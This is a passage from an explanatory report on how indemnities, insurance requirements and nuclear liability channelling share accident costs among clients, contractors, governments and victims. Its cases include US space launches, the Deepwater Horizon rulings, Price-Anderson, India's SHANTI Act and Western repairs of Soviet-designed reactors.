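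Sharing a policy can save a lot of money. Suppose ten contractors each buy $100 million of cover against the same accident, and each insurer sets aside $10 million of capital at a cost of 10% a year. The project then pays $10 million a year for capital. With one shared $100 million policy and one reserve, it would pay $1 million a year. But victims might have collected more than $100 million from ten separate policies.

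The FAA sets the required amount of insurance by estimating the largest loss it can reasonably expect, excluding any harm to outsiders that has less than a 1 in 10 million chance of happening. It can't require more than $500 million for outsiders' claims or $100 million for damage to government property. The agency's guidance, *Financial Responsibility*, stresses that the estimate is not the maximum possible loss.

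Above the required insurance, the government may pay up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars. *U.S. Commercial Launches of Space Nuclear Systems* (Tolliver, Fowler and Merrifield, 2025) puts this at roughly $3.06 billion in 2015 dollars, and adjusting for consumer price inflation since then brings it to about $4 billion. The launch company is responsible for anything beyond that and has no legal duty to insure against it, as Cackley, a GAO official, told Congress.

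In 2012, the required insurance averaged about $99 million per launch, according to SpaceRef's *Commercial Space Launches*, a copy of a GAO summary. The government's layer above that was about $2.7 billion, according to GAO's *Commercial Space Launches* (2012).

| Damage to outsiders | Insurance pays | Government may pay | Launch company owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | Nothing | Nothing |
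| $400 million | $99 million | $301 million | Nothing |
| $3 billion | $99 million | $2.7 billion | $201 million |

The word "may" matters because Congress has to approve the money. Ground Based Space Matters' *U.S. Space Launch and Reentry "Indemnification"* (2018), an article on a space-law blog, argues that, for this reason, the arrangement is not a true indemnity. The blogger admitted never having worked out why the industry likes the arrangement so much. Part of the reason, according to Tolliver and colleagues, is that insurers have long assumed the government would pay.

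The cover also has an expiry date. Congress extended it from September 2025, as SpaceNews reported, and it now applies to launches whose companies submit a complete licence application by 30 September 2028. The amendment history in PolicyRisk's copy of the statute, *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements*, shows that Congress renewed the cover in 2013 and 2014, each time after it had lapsed at the end of the previous December. The statute also limits the compensation plan for a single accident to $1.5 billion with no adjustment for inflation, and it is unclear how that fits with the higher limit on payments. A launch company can plan around a fixed expiry date more easily than around late renewals or unclear limits.

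### Government indemnity for unusually hazardous work

Some government contractors can get a firmer promise under Public Law 85-804, a 1958 statute. The standard clause, *Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804* (1984), was still in the Federal Acquisition Regulation in March 2026. The contract must define which risks are unusually hazardous or nuclear, and the government then covers any losses from them that insurance does not pay. Unlike the launch cover, this promise does not depend on Congress having approved the money beforehand, and the standard clause has no expiry date.

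Suppose a contractor that handles old explosives has $100 million of insurance, and an explosion leads to $600 million in claims. The government pays the remaining $500 million. The exclusion for misconduct applies only to wilful misconduct or bad faith by the contractor's "principal officials", meaning the directors and managers who run the business, a whole plant or a major separate operation. The indemnity still holds if a welder deliberately switches off an alarm, but the contractor can lose it if the manager in charge of the plant orders the alarm switched off.

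According to SamSearch's summary of the clause, *FAR 52.250-1 Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804*, an agency head can also require the contractor to keep its own insurance, and subcontractors get the protection only with prior written approval. A contractor that discovers an undefined hazard halfway through a job could therefore have no cover, much like the crew that found the corroded pipe. Under a law published on govinfo, NASA can offer a similar indemnity for launches, but only up to the same limit as the commercial launch cover.

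### Two "mandatory" templates

A contract can remove protection that the law gives a supplier. Under Swedish law, outsiders can sue only the operator of a nuclear plant for radiation damage, whoever caused the accident. But if a supplier has agreed in writing to pay for such damage, the operator can recover the money from it. Many standard purchasing conditions make suppliers responsible for injuries and property damage in general, and a court could read them as an agreement of this kind. A supplier that relies on the law might not negotiate an exception, and the sale of a $2 million pump could then expose it to the cost of an entire accident.

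Suppliers therefore insist on a nuclear waiver clause. Mildner and Boije describe how head-office lawyers on each side write a template and label it mandatory. Other employees then have to negotiate with two incompatible templates, often without knowing the law behind them, and the talks deadlock.

| Issue | Supplier's usual position | Operator's usual position | Normal result |
|---|---|---|---|
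| Outsiders' claims that the operator has paid | It owes the operator nothing | Its standard conditions may make the supplier pay | Supplier owes nothing |
| Damage to the plant | It is not liable | The supplier should pay | Supplier is not liable |
| Supplier's equipment before handover | The operator should pay | It has no legal duty to pay | Varies |
| Claims in foreign courts | The operator should reimburse it | It must control how the claims are handled | Operator reimburses the supplier |
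| Meaning of radiation damage | A broad definition | The definition in Swedish law | No settled practice |

The row on foreign claims matters most for outsiders. Radiation can cross a border into a country whose courts do not follow the rule that only the operator is liable, and a contract between two companies in Sweden can't take away a foreign victim's right to sue. The supplier can only ask the operator to agree to reimburse it. The operator then needs control of the defence, because otherwise the supplier could accept every claim and have the operator pay.

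Mildner and Boije suggest that the negotiators draft a compromise themselves and send it to both sets of lawyers for approval. Both are practising lawyers, and Mildner has represented many suppliers, so their view of what is normal and reasonable may favour suppliers. But if they are right about the usual outcome, the two sides spend much of their time arguing over points that the supplier nearly always wins.

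### The Deepwater Horizon rulings

In April 2010 a blowout destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico that Transocean owned and BP had hired. Eleven people died and millions of gallons of oil escaped. The drilling contract made Transocean responsible for pollution that started at or above the water's surface from its own fuels and other liquids, and BP responsible for all other pollution. The oil came from the well below, so Transocean asked BP to cover the claims against it, but BP refused to cover all of them.

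BP argued that its promise to indemnify Transocean covered only ordinary negligence. But a general clause in the contract defined every such indemnity to include strict liability and gross negligence (extreme carelessness) unless another clause specifically limited it. Judge Carl Barbier of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana found no such limit (*In re Oil Spill by the Oil Rig “Deepwater Horizon”*, 2012). He ordered BP to cover compensation that Transocean owed to outsiders for the oil from the well, even if Transocean had been grossly negligent.

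BP also argued that public policy forbids an indemnity for gross negligence. Barbier acknowledged that courts will not enforce a release in such a case. A release is a promise by the injured party not to sue, so it leaves that party without compensation. An indemnity changes only who pays, so the fishermen and hoteliers along the coast could still collect.

He refused to let Transocean pass on punitive damages, which courts award to punish and deter, or civil penalties under the Clean Water Act. A penalty loses its purpose if somebody else pays it. Transocean later agreed to pay $1 billion in Clean Water Act penalties in a 2013 settlement with the US government.

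Five days after the Transocean ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana reached the same result for Halliburton, which had cemented the well. BP accused Halliburton of hiding the results of tests on the cement. Judge Barbier agreed that fraud could void an indemnity, but he left open whether Halliburton had committed fraud. He also postponed ruling on BP's argument that Transocean had lost its protection by breaching the contract or increasing BP's risk.

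Oil & Gas Journal's *Judge calls for BP to indemnify Transocean in 2010 gulf oil spill* reports that both companies welcomed parts of the ruling, but Transocean gained more. The $15 billion in the headline of Insurance Journal's *BP Fails to Shift $15 Billion of Gulf Oil Spill Costs* (2012) was close to Transocean's entire 2011 market value of about $16 billion. BP was worth $133 billion. Without the indemnity, the spill might have bankrupted Transocean.

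A later ruling assigned 67% of the responsibility to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton, according to ABA Journal's *BP grossly negligent in Gulf oil spill, federal judge rules*. If each company had to pay its share, every $1 billion of compensation would have cost Transocean $300 million and Halliburton $30 million. The judge found both contractors negligent but not grossly negligent, so they did not have to pay punitive damages.

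The contractors still had to pay their own lawyers during the litigation, because Barbier held that BP need not reimburse defence costs until a court had decided the underlying claims. He also held that BP never had to reimburse what they spent proving their right to the indemnity. The ruling on fault came more than four years after the blowout. Transocean could afford to wait, but a small inspection firm with an equally good indemnity might have gone bankrupt before being reimbursed.

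### Does indemnity make contractors careless?

In the repair example, a contractor with a full indemnity would save nothing by running the extra $1 million round of tests, so on financial grounds alone it would skip them.

One common answer is a deductible, the first part of any loss, which the contractor pays itself. With a $50 million deductible and an even chance of being held liable, the tests save the contractor only $12,500. The deductible would have to reach $4 billion before the tests paid for themselves, and the contractor would then want $22 million for the job instead of $20 million. Deductibles discourage frequent, small accidents much better than rare disasters. It would be simpler for the client to require the tests in the contract and pay the $1 million they cost.

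Deductibles can also leave victims without full compensation if the contractor runs out of money. The launch rules therefore allow a deductible only if the company puts the money in escrow, an account held for the purpose, or shows that it has set the sum aside.

Excluding wilful misconduct from an indemnity deters the worst behaviour, but it does not stop a tired engineer from skipping a check. The indemnity may cover even gross negligence, as it did in BP's contracts.

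A client can use its right to inspect the work to catch such mistakes, but an inspector who depends on the contractor for test results can miss them. BP made this complaint about Halliburton's cement. Inspection also costs money, and a client with few assets has little reason to pay for it.

Barbier thought the reciprocal terms might encourage care. Transocean bore the cost of its crew's deaths and injuries and the loss of its rig, so a reckless act could hurt it as easily as BP. He cited a 2010 article by a lawyer, Christopher Evans, who argues that if payment depends on who gets hurt and not on whose fault it was, both sides have the same reason to make the site safe and can cooperate without worrying about blame. The argument is plausible for a dropped pipe or a fire in the engine room, but weaker for a blowout, because the pollution can cost far more than the rig, and weaker still if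 the contractor has insured the rig.

The disaster is poor evidence either way. Transocean had an indemnity and was negligent, but BP was grossly negligent even though it had agreed to pay for pollution from the well. The launch industry's record is not much more informative. As of 2015, the government had never had to pay an outsider's claim, but the FAA reviews the safety of each launch operation before it grants a licence, so the good record may be due more to the reviews than to the contracts.

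The fuel-tank study is stronger evidence that bearing the cost matters, because tanks leak often enough for researchers to measure a change. Blowouts and reactor accidents are too rare for anyone to compare their frequency before and after a new contract clause.

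## How nuclear law puts liability on the plant operator

A contract between two companies can't take away an outsider's right to sue them, but a legislature can remove or redirect that right. Nuclear law does this in most countries with nuclear plants. The operator has to pay for radiation damage to outsiders, whoever caused the accident, and the firms that build and repair reactors normally pay those outsiders nothing. Lawyers call this channelling, and it grew out of a shortage of insurance in the United States.

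### Why Congress acted in 1957

During the Second World War, the US government hired industrial companies to build and run its atomic plants. The companies could not buy ordinary insurance against a nuclear accident, so the government promised to reimburse them for claims. Most of these promises applied only if the money was available, according to Brown's *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (2021), which was written for a contractors' group.

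In 1954 Congress let private companies own and run reactors, but uncertainty about liability slowed them down. A severe accident might have led to claims far above $60 million, the most coverage that insurers would offer. At hearings in 1956, Westinghouse vice president Charles Weaver said that the company's government indemnities depended on available funds, did not cover liabilities that arose after the work ended and left out Westinghouse's suppliers. Chief Justice Burger later wrote in a Supreme Court opinion that utilities and component makers had expressed a "categorical unwillingness" to take part without a limit on their liability.

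Congress considered several remedies. One bill, from Representative Melvin Price, would have had the government indemnify owners, builders and suppliers without limit. A rival bill would have limited the liability of a plant's owner and its contractors to twice the plant's original cost. The Price-Anderson Act, passed in September 1957, combined an indemnity with a limit on liability. Insurance covered the first $60 million and the government covered the next $500 million, and nobody owed anything above that. The total of $560 million was worth about $5 billion in 2019 dollars, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report to Congress for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors.

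Reactor owners gradually took over the government's share. A 1975 amendment requires every owner of a large reactor to contribute, at first up to $5 million per reactor, if an accident at anyone's plant uses up that plant's insurance. When the 80th large reactor received its licence in 1982, these contributions could total $400 million. Together with $160 million of insurance, that reached the $560 million limit, so the government's indemnity for large reactors ended.

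Companies asking Congress for protection had a reason to exaggerate their reluctance, so their actions are better evidence than their testimony. In August 1987 the Energy Department's authority to sign new Price-Anderson indemnities lapsed for just over a year. During that time, the University of California renewed its contracts to run three national laboratories, including Los Alamos, and two other contractors renewed theirs, but General Electric refused a contract for a nuclear power project. All of them could have had the narrower government indemnity for unusually hazardous work under Public Law 85-804. The university's alternative was to close the laboratories. Brown's account therefore suggests that the narrower indemnity was enough for some contractors but not for others, though none had to work without any protection.

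### The parts of the rule

European countries agreed to put liability on the plant operator in the Paris Convention of 1960, and the Vienna Convention of 1963 opened a similar system to the rest of the world. National laws differ in detail, but most have the same seven parts. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, describes them in its guide *Liability for Nuclear Damage*.

The operator is liable without fault. A farmer whose land is contaminated has to show that the accident caused the damage, but not why the accident happened. American law reaches a similar result less directly. Tort rules vary by state, and in the 1960s some states might not have imposed strict liability for a reactor accident. A 1966 amendment to the Price-Anderson Act therefore makes companies give up most of their legal defences after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", meaning a severe release that meets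 set criteria. The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania did not meet those criteria, although the Price-Anderson insurance still paid.

The operator's liability is also exclusive, so victims cannot sue anyone else and do not have to work out whether a designer, a welder or a pump maker was at fault. Thomas and Heffron (2012) point out in *Third Party Nuclear Liability* that suppliers do not need their own nuclear liability insurance. Insurers can then commit their whole capacity to one customer, as they can with the single policy for a space launch.

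Most countries cap the amount that the operator owes. Some, including Germany and Japan, do not.

Every operator must carry insurance or other financial security, which deals with the judgment-proof problem up to the required amount. A country that caps liability can set the required security equal to the cap. Where liability is unlimited, the security covers only part of what the operator could owe. Germany, for example, has unlimited liability and requires security of €2.5 billion per plant.

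The original conventions generally gave victims ten years to claim, and the newer ones allow longer for death and personal injury. The World Nuclear Association considers a 30-year period for injuries commercially uninsurable. In the United States, victims of an extraordinary occurrence have three years from when they learned, or should have learned, of the injury and its cause, so a claim can come decades after the event.

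The courts of one country, normally the one where the accident happened, hear all the claims. This prevents victims from looking for a friendlier court abroad and lets the court divide a limited sum among all of them. In the United States, federal courts have had authority over these cases since 1988. Before payments can exceed 15% of the available funds, a federal court must approve a plan for sharing out the money, according to the NRC.

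Finally, the state may pay some of the damage above the operator's limit. European governments have agreed on specific sums. In the United States, Congress has promised only to review the accident and do what it considers necessary, without saying where the money would come from.

### Legal and economic channelling

Under the Paris and Vienna conventions, a court can hold only the operator liable to outsiders, which is called legal channelling. American law uses economic channelling, under which victims can still sue the repair firm and a court can find it liable, but the operator's financial cover pays the damages. The World Nuclear Association attributes the difference to state laws that forbid legal channelling. Replacing state law with a federal tort for nuclear accidents also met considerable resistance when Congress debated the 1966 amendment.

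Arceneaux and colleagues call the American cover "omnibus" because it protects anyone who may be liable, whatever their connection to the plant. After Three Mile Island, it protected the owners, the operator and the companies that had supplied designs, engineering, maintenance and equipment. A single law firm represented all the defendants.

The American amounts are much larger than those in the treaties. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the insurance for each plant site at $500 million. Owners must then contribute up to $158 million for each of 95 reactors, one of which no longer operates. A 5% surcharge can bring the total to about $16.3 billion. Congress has extended the NRC's authority to cover new reactors through 2065.

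The treaties state some amounts in special drawing rights (SDRs), a unit of account that the International Monetary Fund defines. One SDR was worth about $1.40 in April 2026.

| System | Operator's liability or cover | Money from others |
|---|---|---|
| United States, large reactors | $500 million of insurance per site | Up to about $15.8 billion from all reactor owners |
| Paris Convention, as revised in 2004 | €700 million | €500 million from the state and €300 million from member countries, under the linked Brussels convention |
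| Vienna Convention, 1963 | At least $5 million | No fixed sum |
| Vienna Convention, as revised in 1997 | At least 300 million SDRs, about $420 million | No fixed sum |
| Convention on Supplementary Compensation | 300 million SDRs, about $420 million | A shared fund from member countries |

The revised Paris amounts took effect in January 2022. Greece, Portugal and Turkey belong to the Paris Convention but not the Brussels Convention, so their victims cannot count on the extra layers of compensation. Countries may go further than the treaties require, as Britain is doing by raising its operators' liability to €1.2 billion by 2027.

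The Convention on Supplementary Compensation took effect in 2015 and had 12 members by April 2026, including the United States, Japan, India and Britain. It lets countries with different national liability systems share one fund, and a special provision allows the United States to keep economic channelling. Members contribute mainly according to their reactor capacity, at about 300 SDRs per megawatt of heat output, so a member would pay roughly $1.3 million for each reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat (about 1,000 megawatts of electricity).

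### One faulty repair under three rules

Suppose the contractor in the earlier example, which earns $20 million for replacing a cooling valve, fits the valve badly and skips a test. Two years later the valve fails, and radiation does $10 billion of damage to homes, farms and people near the plant. The operator has $500 million in assets.

Under ordinary tort law, the neighbours sue the operator, the repair firm and the valve maker, and the three argue about whose mistake caused the accident. If the court finds the operator and the repair firm negligent and makes each liable for the whole loss, the operator pays its $500 million and goes bankrupt, and the repair firm owes the other $9.5 billion. The large engineering group, worth more than $10 billion, would pay in full and lose most of its wealth. The firm worth $100 million would go bankrupt too, and the victims would collect $600 million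 in total.

Legal channelling changes the outcome because the neighbours can sue only the operator. They don't have to prove that anyone made a mistake, and the repair firm owes them nothing, even if it admits that its crew skipped the test. Suppose the plant is in a European country that uses the Paris and Brussels amounts and caps its operators' liability at €700 million, and that the damage is €10 billion. The neighbours receive €700 million from the operator or its insurers, €500 million from the government and €300 million from the other member countries. Whether they receive any of the remaining €8.5 billion depends on the government.

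In the United States, the neighbours can sue the repair firm as well as the operator. If the accident counts as an extraordinary occurrence, they don't need to prove fault. Whichever company loses, the insurers pay the first $500 million. The owners of the 95 reactors, some of which are thousands of miles away, pay the other $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor. The law limits each reactor's contribution to about $24.7 million a year, so payment takes five years. The repair firm takes part in the lawsuit but pays no damages. The victims do much better than they would in Europe.

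Channelling also removes most of the bidding problem. The large group refused the $20 million job when it thought a court would probably hold it liable for an accident, because its expected liability was $10 million. With no liability to outsiders, it can accept any price above its $18 million cost, and so can the firm worth $100 million. Their lawyers' views about the courts no longer affect the price, and the poorer firm loses the advantage of being unable to pay.

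### What still reaches the contractor

Channelling covers nuclear damage to outsiders. If a crane drops a steel beam on a passer-by, the usual tort rules apply because no radiation is released. Several larger risks also remain.

The most expensive loss may be the plant itself. Under the Paris Convention, the operator's liability to third parties does not include damage to the plant or to property used there. If the faulty valve destroys a $5 billion reactor, whether the operator can recover from the repair firm depends on the contract and ordinary law. That is why suppliers ask plant owners for waivers. The repair firm must also bear the loss of its own on-site tools and cranes, though Thomas and Heffron note that it can include this risk in its price.

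The conventions, like Swedish law, also let an operator recover the money from a supplier that has expressly agreed to this in a contract. Thomas and Heffron suggest that a supplier could accept such a term but cap the amount, for example at the value of the contract. Thomas worked as a lawyer for the engineering company AMEC, which helped fund the study, so their view that suppliers are "over exposed" is partly a supplier's view.

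Another exception lets the operator recover compensation from an individual who meant to cause nuclear damage. According to the convention's official explanatory notes, this right does not extend to the individual's employer. A welder who deliberately weakens a pipe to cause such damage could owe the whole compensation bill, which few welders could pay, while the firm that hired the welder would owe nothing.

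The rule also depends on where the accident happens and where the victims live. In April 2026 the Paris and Vienna conventions together covered about 170 operating reactors. China, which belongs to none of the conventions, and other countries with large programmes have their own laws. Austria signed the Paris Convention but never ratified it, so the treaty does not oblige an Austrian court to turn away a claim against a foreign supplier after an accident in a neighbouring country. This is a risk for a supplier with offices and bank accounts in Austria. Price-Anderson also offers little protection abroad, because its foreign cover applies only to nuclear material that the US government owns. American firms that worked on Soviet-designed reactors therefore could not rely on it.

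The Paris Convention does not cover military sites, uranium mines or nuclear fusion plants. In 2012 Thomas and Heffron warned that companies working on ITER, the international fusion project in France, could face unlimited liability.

American nuclear suppliers may owe money for an accident they did not cause. If a member country of the Convention on Supplementary Compensation has an accident, the United States may have to contribute to the convention's shared fund. A 2007 law makes American nuclear suppliers reimburse the government for that contribution when the accident falls outside Price-Anderson. The Energy Department estimated that this could cost suppliers up to $150 million. As of early 2025, the department was still working on the formula for dividing the cost, so a supplier could not yet calculate its share.

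### India's departure from the rule

In 2008 an agreement with the United States opened India's nuclear programme to international partners. Two years later India's parliament passed the Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act. Like other nuclear laws, it made the operator liable without fault and capped the amount, at 15 billion rupees for reactors above 10 megawatts. But section 17(b) let the operator recover what it had paid from a supplier of defective equipment or substandard services, even if the defect was hidden and the contract said nothing about recourse.

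This clause conflicted with the international conventions. *SHANTI Act*, a guide by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, describes the result as "open ended liability" and a key reason why foreign reactor companies were reluctant to enter the market. That description may be too strong, because an operator can hardly recover more than it has paid, and the law capped its payments at 15 billion rupees (very roughly $160 million at recent exchange rates). A reactor supplier could have added that risk to its price. In 2015 Indian insurers also set up a pool of the same size to cover operators and suppliers. If the clause had been the only obstacle, the pool should have removed much of it. Either foreign firms did not trust the cap to limit their exposure, or they had other reasons to stay away.

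Few foreign partnerships followed. Japan signed a nuclear cooperation treaty with India in 2016, but Jiji Press' *Little Progress Seen in Japan's Nuclear Plant Exports to India* reported in November 2026 that it had led to no concrete progress on exports. A planned 9,900-megawatt French project at Jaitapur stalled for years. Russia was the main exception. Tongia's *Nuclear ecosystem’s big risk is safe fuel supply, not finance* notes that work on Russia's reactors at Kudankulam had begun before the 2008 agreement. India's state-owned nuclear company also kept building reactors of its own design.

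In December 2025 India replaced the 2010 law with the SHANTI Act. An operator can now recover from a supplier only if their contract allows it or if somebody intended to cause nuclear damage. This is close to the rule in the conventions. Caps on the operator's liability range from 1 billion rupees for the smallest reactors to 30 billion for the largest, and the government pays above the cap. The Act also lets private Indian companies and joint ventures apply to build and run nuclear plants.

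By late 2026, India's SHANTI Act had led mostly to meetings and paperwork. In August the government published draft rules that would require operators to hold insurance or other security, according to Jacob's *SHANTI Act draft rules set operator liability, financial safeguards* (2026). The New Indian Express' *US nuclear industry set to make detailed submissions to India* (2026) described American companies' plans to comment on the drafts. The French state-owned company EDF met Indian officials in September to discuss reactors. In October the law firm King, Stubb & Kasiva's guide *Small Modular Reactors In India* (2026) explained that commercial projects still depended on implementing rules and individual approvals. Jiji Press found no concrete progress on Japanese exports even under the new law.

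Price is probably an important part of the explanation. According to The Indian Express' *SHANTI Act push*, the high expected price of electricity from Jaitapur is one of the main obstacles to the project, and industry executives expect India to build mostly its own, cheaper reactors at first. Foreign suppliers also had few possible customers before 2025, because only the state could operate nuclear plants. Most foreign reactors need enriched uranium, which India lacks the facilities to produce for them, so a buyer would depend on imported fuel. Tongia also cites financing and the risk of cost overruns.

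Comparing the suppliers doesn't show how much section 17(b) deterred them. State ownership may have helped Russia's companies accept the liability at Kudankulam, since a government can absorb losses that would frighten a private company, but EDF is also state-owned and Jaitapur still stalled. The simplest reading is that section 17(b) gave companies a good reason to stay out of an already unattractive market, and that removing it was necessary for some of them but not enough. A year is too short to test this, since reactor negotiations can take many years. Even a rush of orders would be hard to interpret, because the 2025 law changed supplier liability and ended the state's monopoly at the same time.

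### Who bears the cost

Critics of channelling argue that it moves the cost of accidents from the industry to taxpayers and victims. The Congressional Research Service reports that opponents call Price-Anderson an unjustified subsidy that distorts energy markets. Supporters reply that the system has given victims a secure source of money at little cost to taxpayers.

The subsidy may be small for large reactors. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that full cover, rather than $10 billion of cover, would probably add less than 1% to the cost of electricity from a new plant. Insurers have suggested that another $10 billion to $15 billion of cover for catastrophic accidents could cost 0.1 to 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. The operator of a reactor that generates 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year would then pay $8 million to $16 million a year for the extra cover, compared with an average premium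 of about $1.3 million per American site in 2019. That would add 1% to 2% to the cost of electricity produced at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The insurers' offer came with conditions, including a narrower definition of nuclear damage, so victims would not have received full protection even at that price.

Small American reactors get more direct help. In early 2025, a plant with six 77-megawatt reactors needed only one insurance policy of up to $74 million and did not have to join the system of contributions from other owners. The government would cover damage above the policy, up to a total of $560 million, the same total as in 1957. An NRC staff paper (Doane 2021, in *United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2021 Report to Congress*) concluded that it would be prudent to consider whether this was fair to larger plants, and that the agency could fix any unfairness without a new law.

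The harm to victims could be much larger than the subsidy. Arceneaux and colleagues collected American plant owners' estimates of the off-site costs of their worst projected accidents, which ranged from $6 billion to $57 billion. The American funds would cover the low end in full but less than a third of the high end. The European total of €1.5 billion would not cover even the low end. If the whole $15 billion from American reactor owners were needed, the annual limit would spread the payments over about seven years.

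The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan cost even more. The operator, Tepco, had unlimited liability, but Japanese law required only 120 billion yen of financial security. By late 2025, evacuees had received over 11 trillion yen, more than 90 times that sum, through a state-backed body. Tepco's repayments could take up to 42 years. The World Nuclear Association attributes much of the cost to government decisions to keep people out of areas with low radiation. Japan's experience suggests that removing the cap on liability does little for victims unless someone with enough money backs the operator.

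Channelling also puts the assets of rich suppliers out of the victims' reach. In the example, the large engineering group could have paid $9.5 billion under tort law, but under legal channelling it pays nothing. Defenders reply that such a defendant may not exist, and that victims would wait years to find out. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this argument in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978). People living near two planned nuclear plants in North and South Carolina had challenged the $560 million limit as unconstitutional, and a trial court had agreed with them. The Supreme Court reversed. It considered an assured fund that didn't require victims to prove fault a fair substitute for an uncertain claim against a utility or component maker that might soon run out of money.

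This reply is strongest when the supplier is small. A repair firm worth $100 million would add almost nothing to a $10 billion fund, so victims lose little if they can't sue it. They could lose far more if they can't sue a wealthy reactor maker. Economic channelling with a large fund handles this problem better than the European version, because other reactor owners make up for the money the supplier doesn't pay.

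### Do protected suppliers take less care?

The trial court in *Duke Power* also found that the limit on liability "tends to encourage irresponsibility" among plant builders and owners. Burger answered that the limit did not weaken the government's review of a plant before licensing, and that after an accident the utility itself would probably suffer the largest losses, perhaps even bankruptcy.

Both answers work better for the operator than for a repair firm. In the earlier example, an extra $1 million round of tests lowers the chance of an accident from 0.2% to 0.15%. With no liability to outsiders and a waiver from the operator, the repair firm saves nothing by running them, but the operator would lose its plant in an accident. If the plant is worth $5 billion, the tests save the operator an expected $2.5 million, so it should be willing to pay for them and require them in the contract.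 But American owners can insure their plants for up to $2.75 billion. With that insurance, the tests save the operator only about $1.1 million, barely more than they cost, so it has little reason to pay for them unless the insurer requires them. The operator also has to know that the tests are worth running, and the repair firm may understand the valve better.

Congress faced this problem in the 1980s with the companies that ran the Energy Department's nuclear sites, which had a full government indemnity and did not have to buy insurance. After severe criticism of safety and environmental problems at the sites, some members of Congress proposed letting the department recover compensation payments from its contractors. Contractors warned that they would decline to work without protection like Price-Anderson's, and that the government might have to rely on less competent firms with few assets.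 In 1988 Congress rejected that proposal and chose civil fines and stronger criminal penalties for safety violations. In 2005 it rejected a narrower proposal to let the government recover money after intentional misconduct.

A regulator can fine a contractor for skipping a test even if no accident follows, whereas liability matters only after a rare disaster. But fines depend on inspectors finding the violation. For nonprofit contractors, the law also limits fines to the management fee, which may make them too small to deter violations.

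The record of payments is at best weak evidence that indemnity weakens safety. From 1957 to 2018, American nuclear insurers paid about $522 million for 243 alleged incidents, including about $71 million for Three Mile Island, and no accident's claims exceeded the first layer of insurance. Two Energy Department sites had large settlements, of about $78 million at Fernald and $325 million at Rocky Flats. The sites where contractors had full indemnity and no insurer to satisfy were also the ones severely criticized for safety problems, as opponents of indemnity might expect. But many of these sites were ageing weapons plants that operated under different rules from commercial reactors, and poor government oversight could explain their problems just as well.

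India's 2010 law, unlike channelling laws elsewhere, made suppliers liable for defects. But so few new foreign suppliers entered the market that nobody can tell whether the threat of recourse would have made them more careful.

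## Reactor repairs in the former Soviet Union that stalled over liability

Rules that put all liability on the plant operator protect foreign suppliers only in countries that have adopted them. In the early 1990s, most countries with Soviet-designed reactors had not. Western governments offered to pay for repairs, but many of the firms that could have done the work refused.

The offer came from a July 1992 summit in Munich, where the Group of Seven (G7) industrial countries announced an emergency plan for 58 reactors in the former Soviet Union and in central and eastern Europe. According to GAO, Western experts thought that 25 of them fell well below international safety standards and could not be upgraded economically. These 25 lacked a containment structure, the steel-lined concrete shell that holds in radioactive material after an accident, and 15 of them were the type that exploded at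 Chernobyl in 1986. Replacing the worst plants would have cost about $20 billion and taken eight to ten years, so the G7 planned to make them safer until their owners could close them. The plan combined staff training, stronger national regulators and urgent technical repairs.

### Two years of courses and studies

By May 1994 donors had pledged about $785 million but had finished projects worth only $57 million, or 7%. The donors' database listed 124 training activities, 117 safety assessments and 102 proposals for upgrades, compared with 101 activities that involved making or supplying equipment and only six arrangements for maintenance at a plant.

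American deliveries leaned further towards training. By March 1994 the United States had delivered goods and courses worth about $2.7 million to Russia and Ukraine. About a tenth of that, $270,000, was hardware for the plants, mostly sealant for leaks. The plants received almost as much office equipment by value.

Foratom, the European nuclear industry's association, blamed liability for the stalled repairs. Its secretary general, Jonathan Heller, said in early 1994 that donors had allocated or spent much of the G7 money, mainly on design analysis and retraining. The $1 billion in loans for hardware repairs was largely unspent. "We're at the point where we can't do any more" safety-related work, he said, according to the Los Angeles Times.

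This pattern fits the earlier calculation, in which a firm that refuses to repair a plant will still agree to study it. Foratom's members stood to gain from better legal protection, so its account calls for some caution. Plant owners also have to repay loans, unlike grants, and some may have had their own reasons not to borrow. But GAO, which had no contracts at stake, also concluded that fear of liability was delaying equipment and technical services.

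### A promise that contractors could not enforce

The United States tried to remove the fear of liability in late 1993 by signing agreements with Russia and Ukraine. The Russian agreement offered broad protection on paper. Russia promised not to sue the US government, its contractors or their suppliers over damage to Russian property. It also promised to defend and reimburse them if third parties in any country sued after a nuclear accident in Russia. This promise had no upper limit and would remain in force after the agreement ended or the reactors were sold.

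The promise's main weakness was that the two governments had made it to each other rather than to the contractors. Contractors expected that if victims in Poland won $200 million from an American engineering firm and Russia refused to reimburse it, the firm would have to ask the State Department to press the claim. American diplomats might have given other business with Moscow priority.

Russia had also kept its sovereign immunity, which normally prevents a state from being sued without its consent, and it did not accept any court's authority over outsiders' claims. Brubaker and Spector argue in *Liability and Western Nonproliferation Assistance to Russia* (2003) that Russia could use this immunity to avoid paying. Brubaker was a lawyer at a Norwegian research institute, and Spector had worked on nonproliferation at the US Energy Department.

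In April 1994 Brookhaven National Laboratory's associate director told GAO that the board of Associated Universities, which ran the laboratory, had decided not to undertake risk-reduction work in the former Soviet Union. Many of the engineering firms Brookhaven had selected were also refusing further work. Brookhaven's refusal did more damage than any single firm's because the laboratory managed the contracts for the whole American programme, and even firms willing to do work such as fitting fire doors needed somebody to hire them.

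In June 1994 one contractor offered to proceed if the US government gave assurances that it would seek to enforce the agreements and, if necessary, consider helping with claims in American courts. These assurances would have committed the government to much less than an indemnity would, but a month later it still had not sent a letter providing them.

The U.S. government also had reason to be careful about giving aid. Brubaker and Spector give the example of an accident at a Russian plant that causes $50 million of uncompensated damage in the United States. If the United States had given no aid, it would lose the $50 million. If its aid made it liable for all the damage, it could owe many billions.

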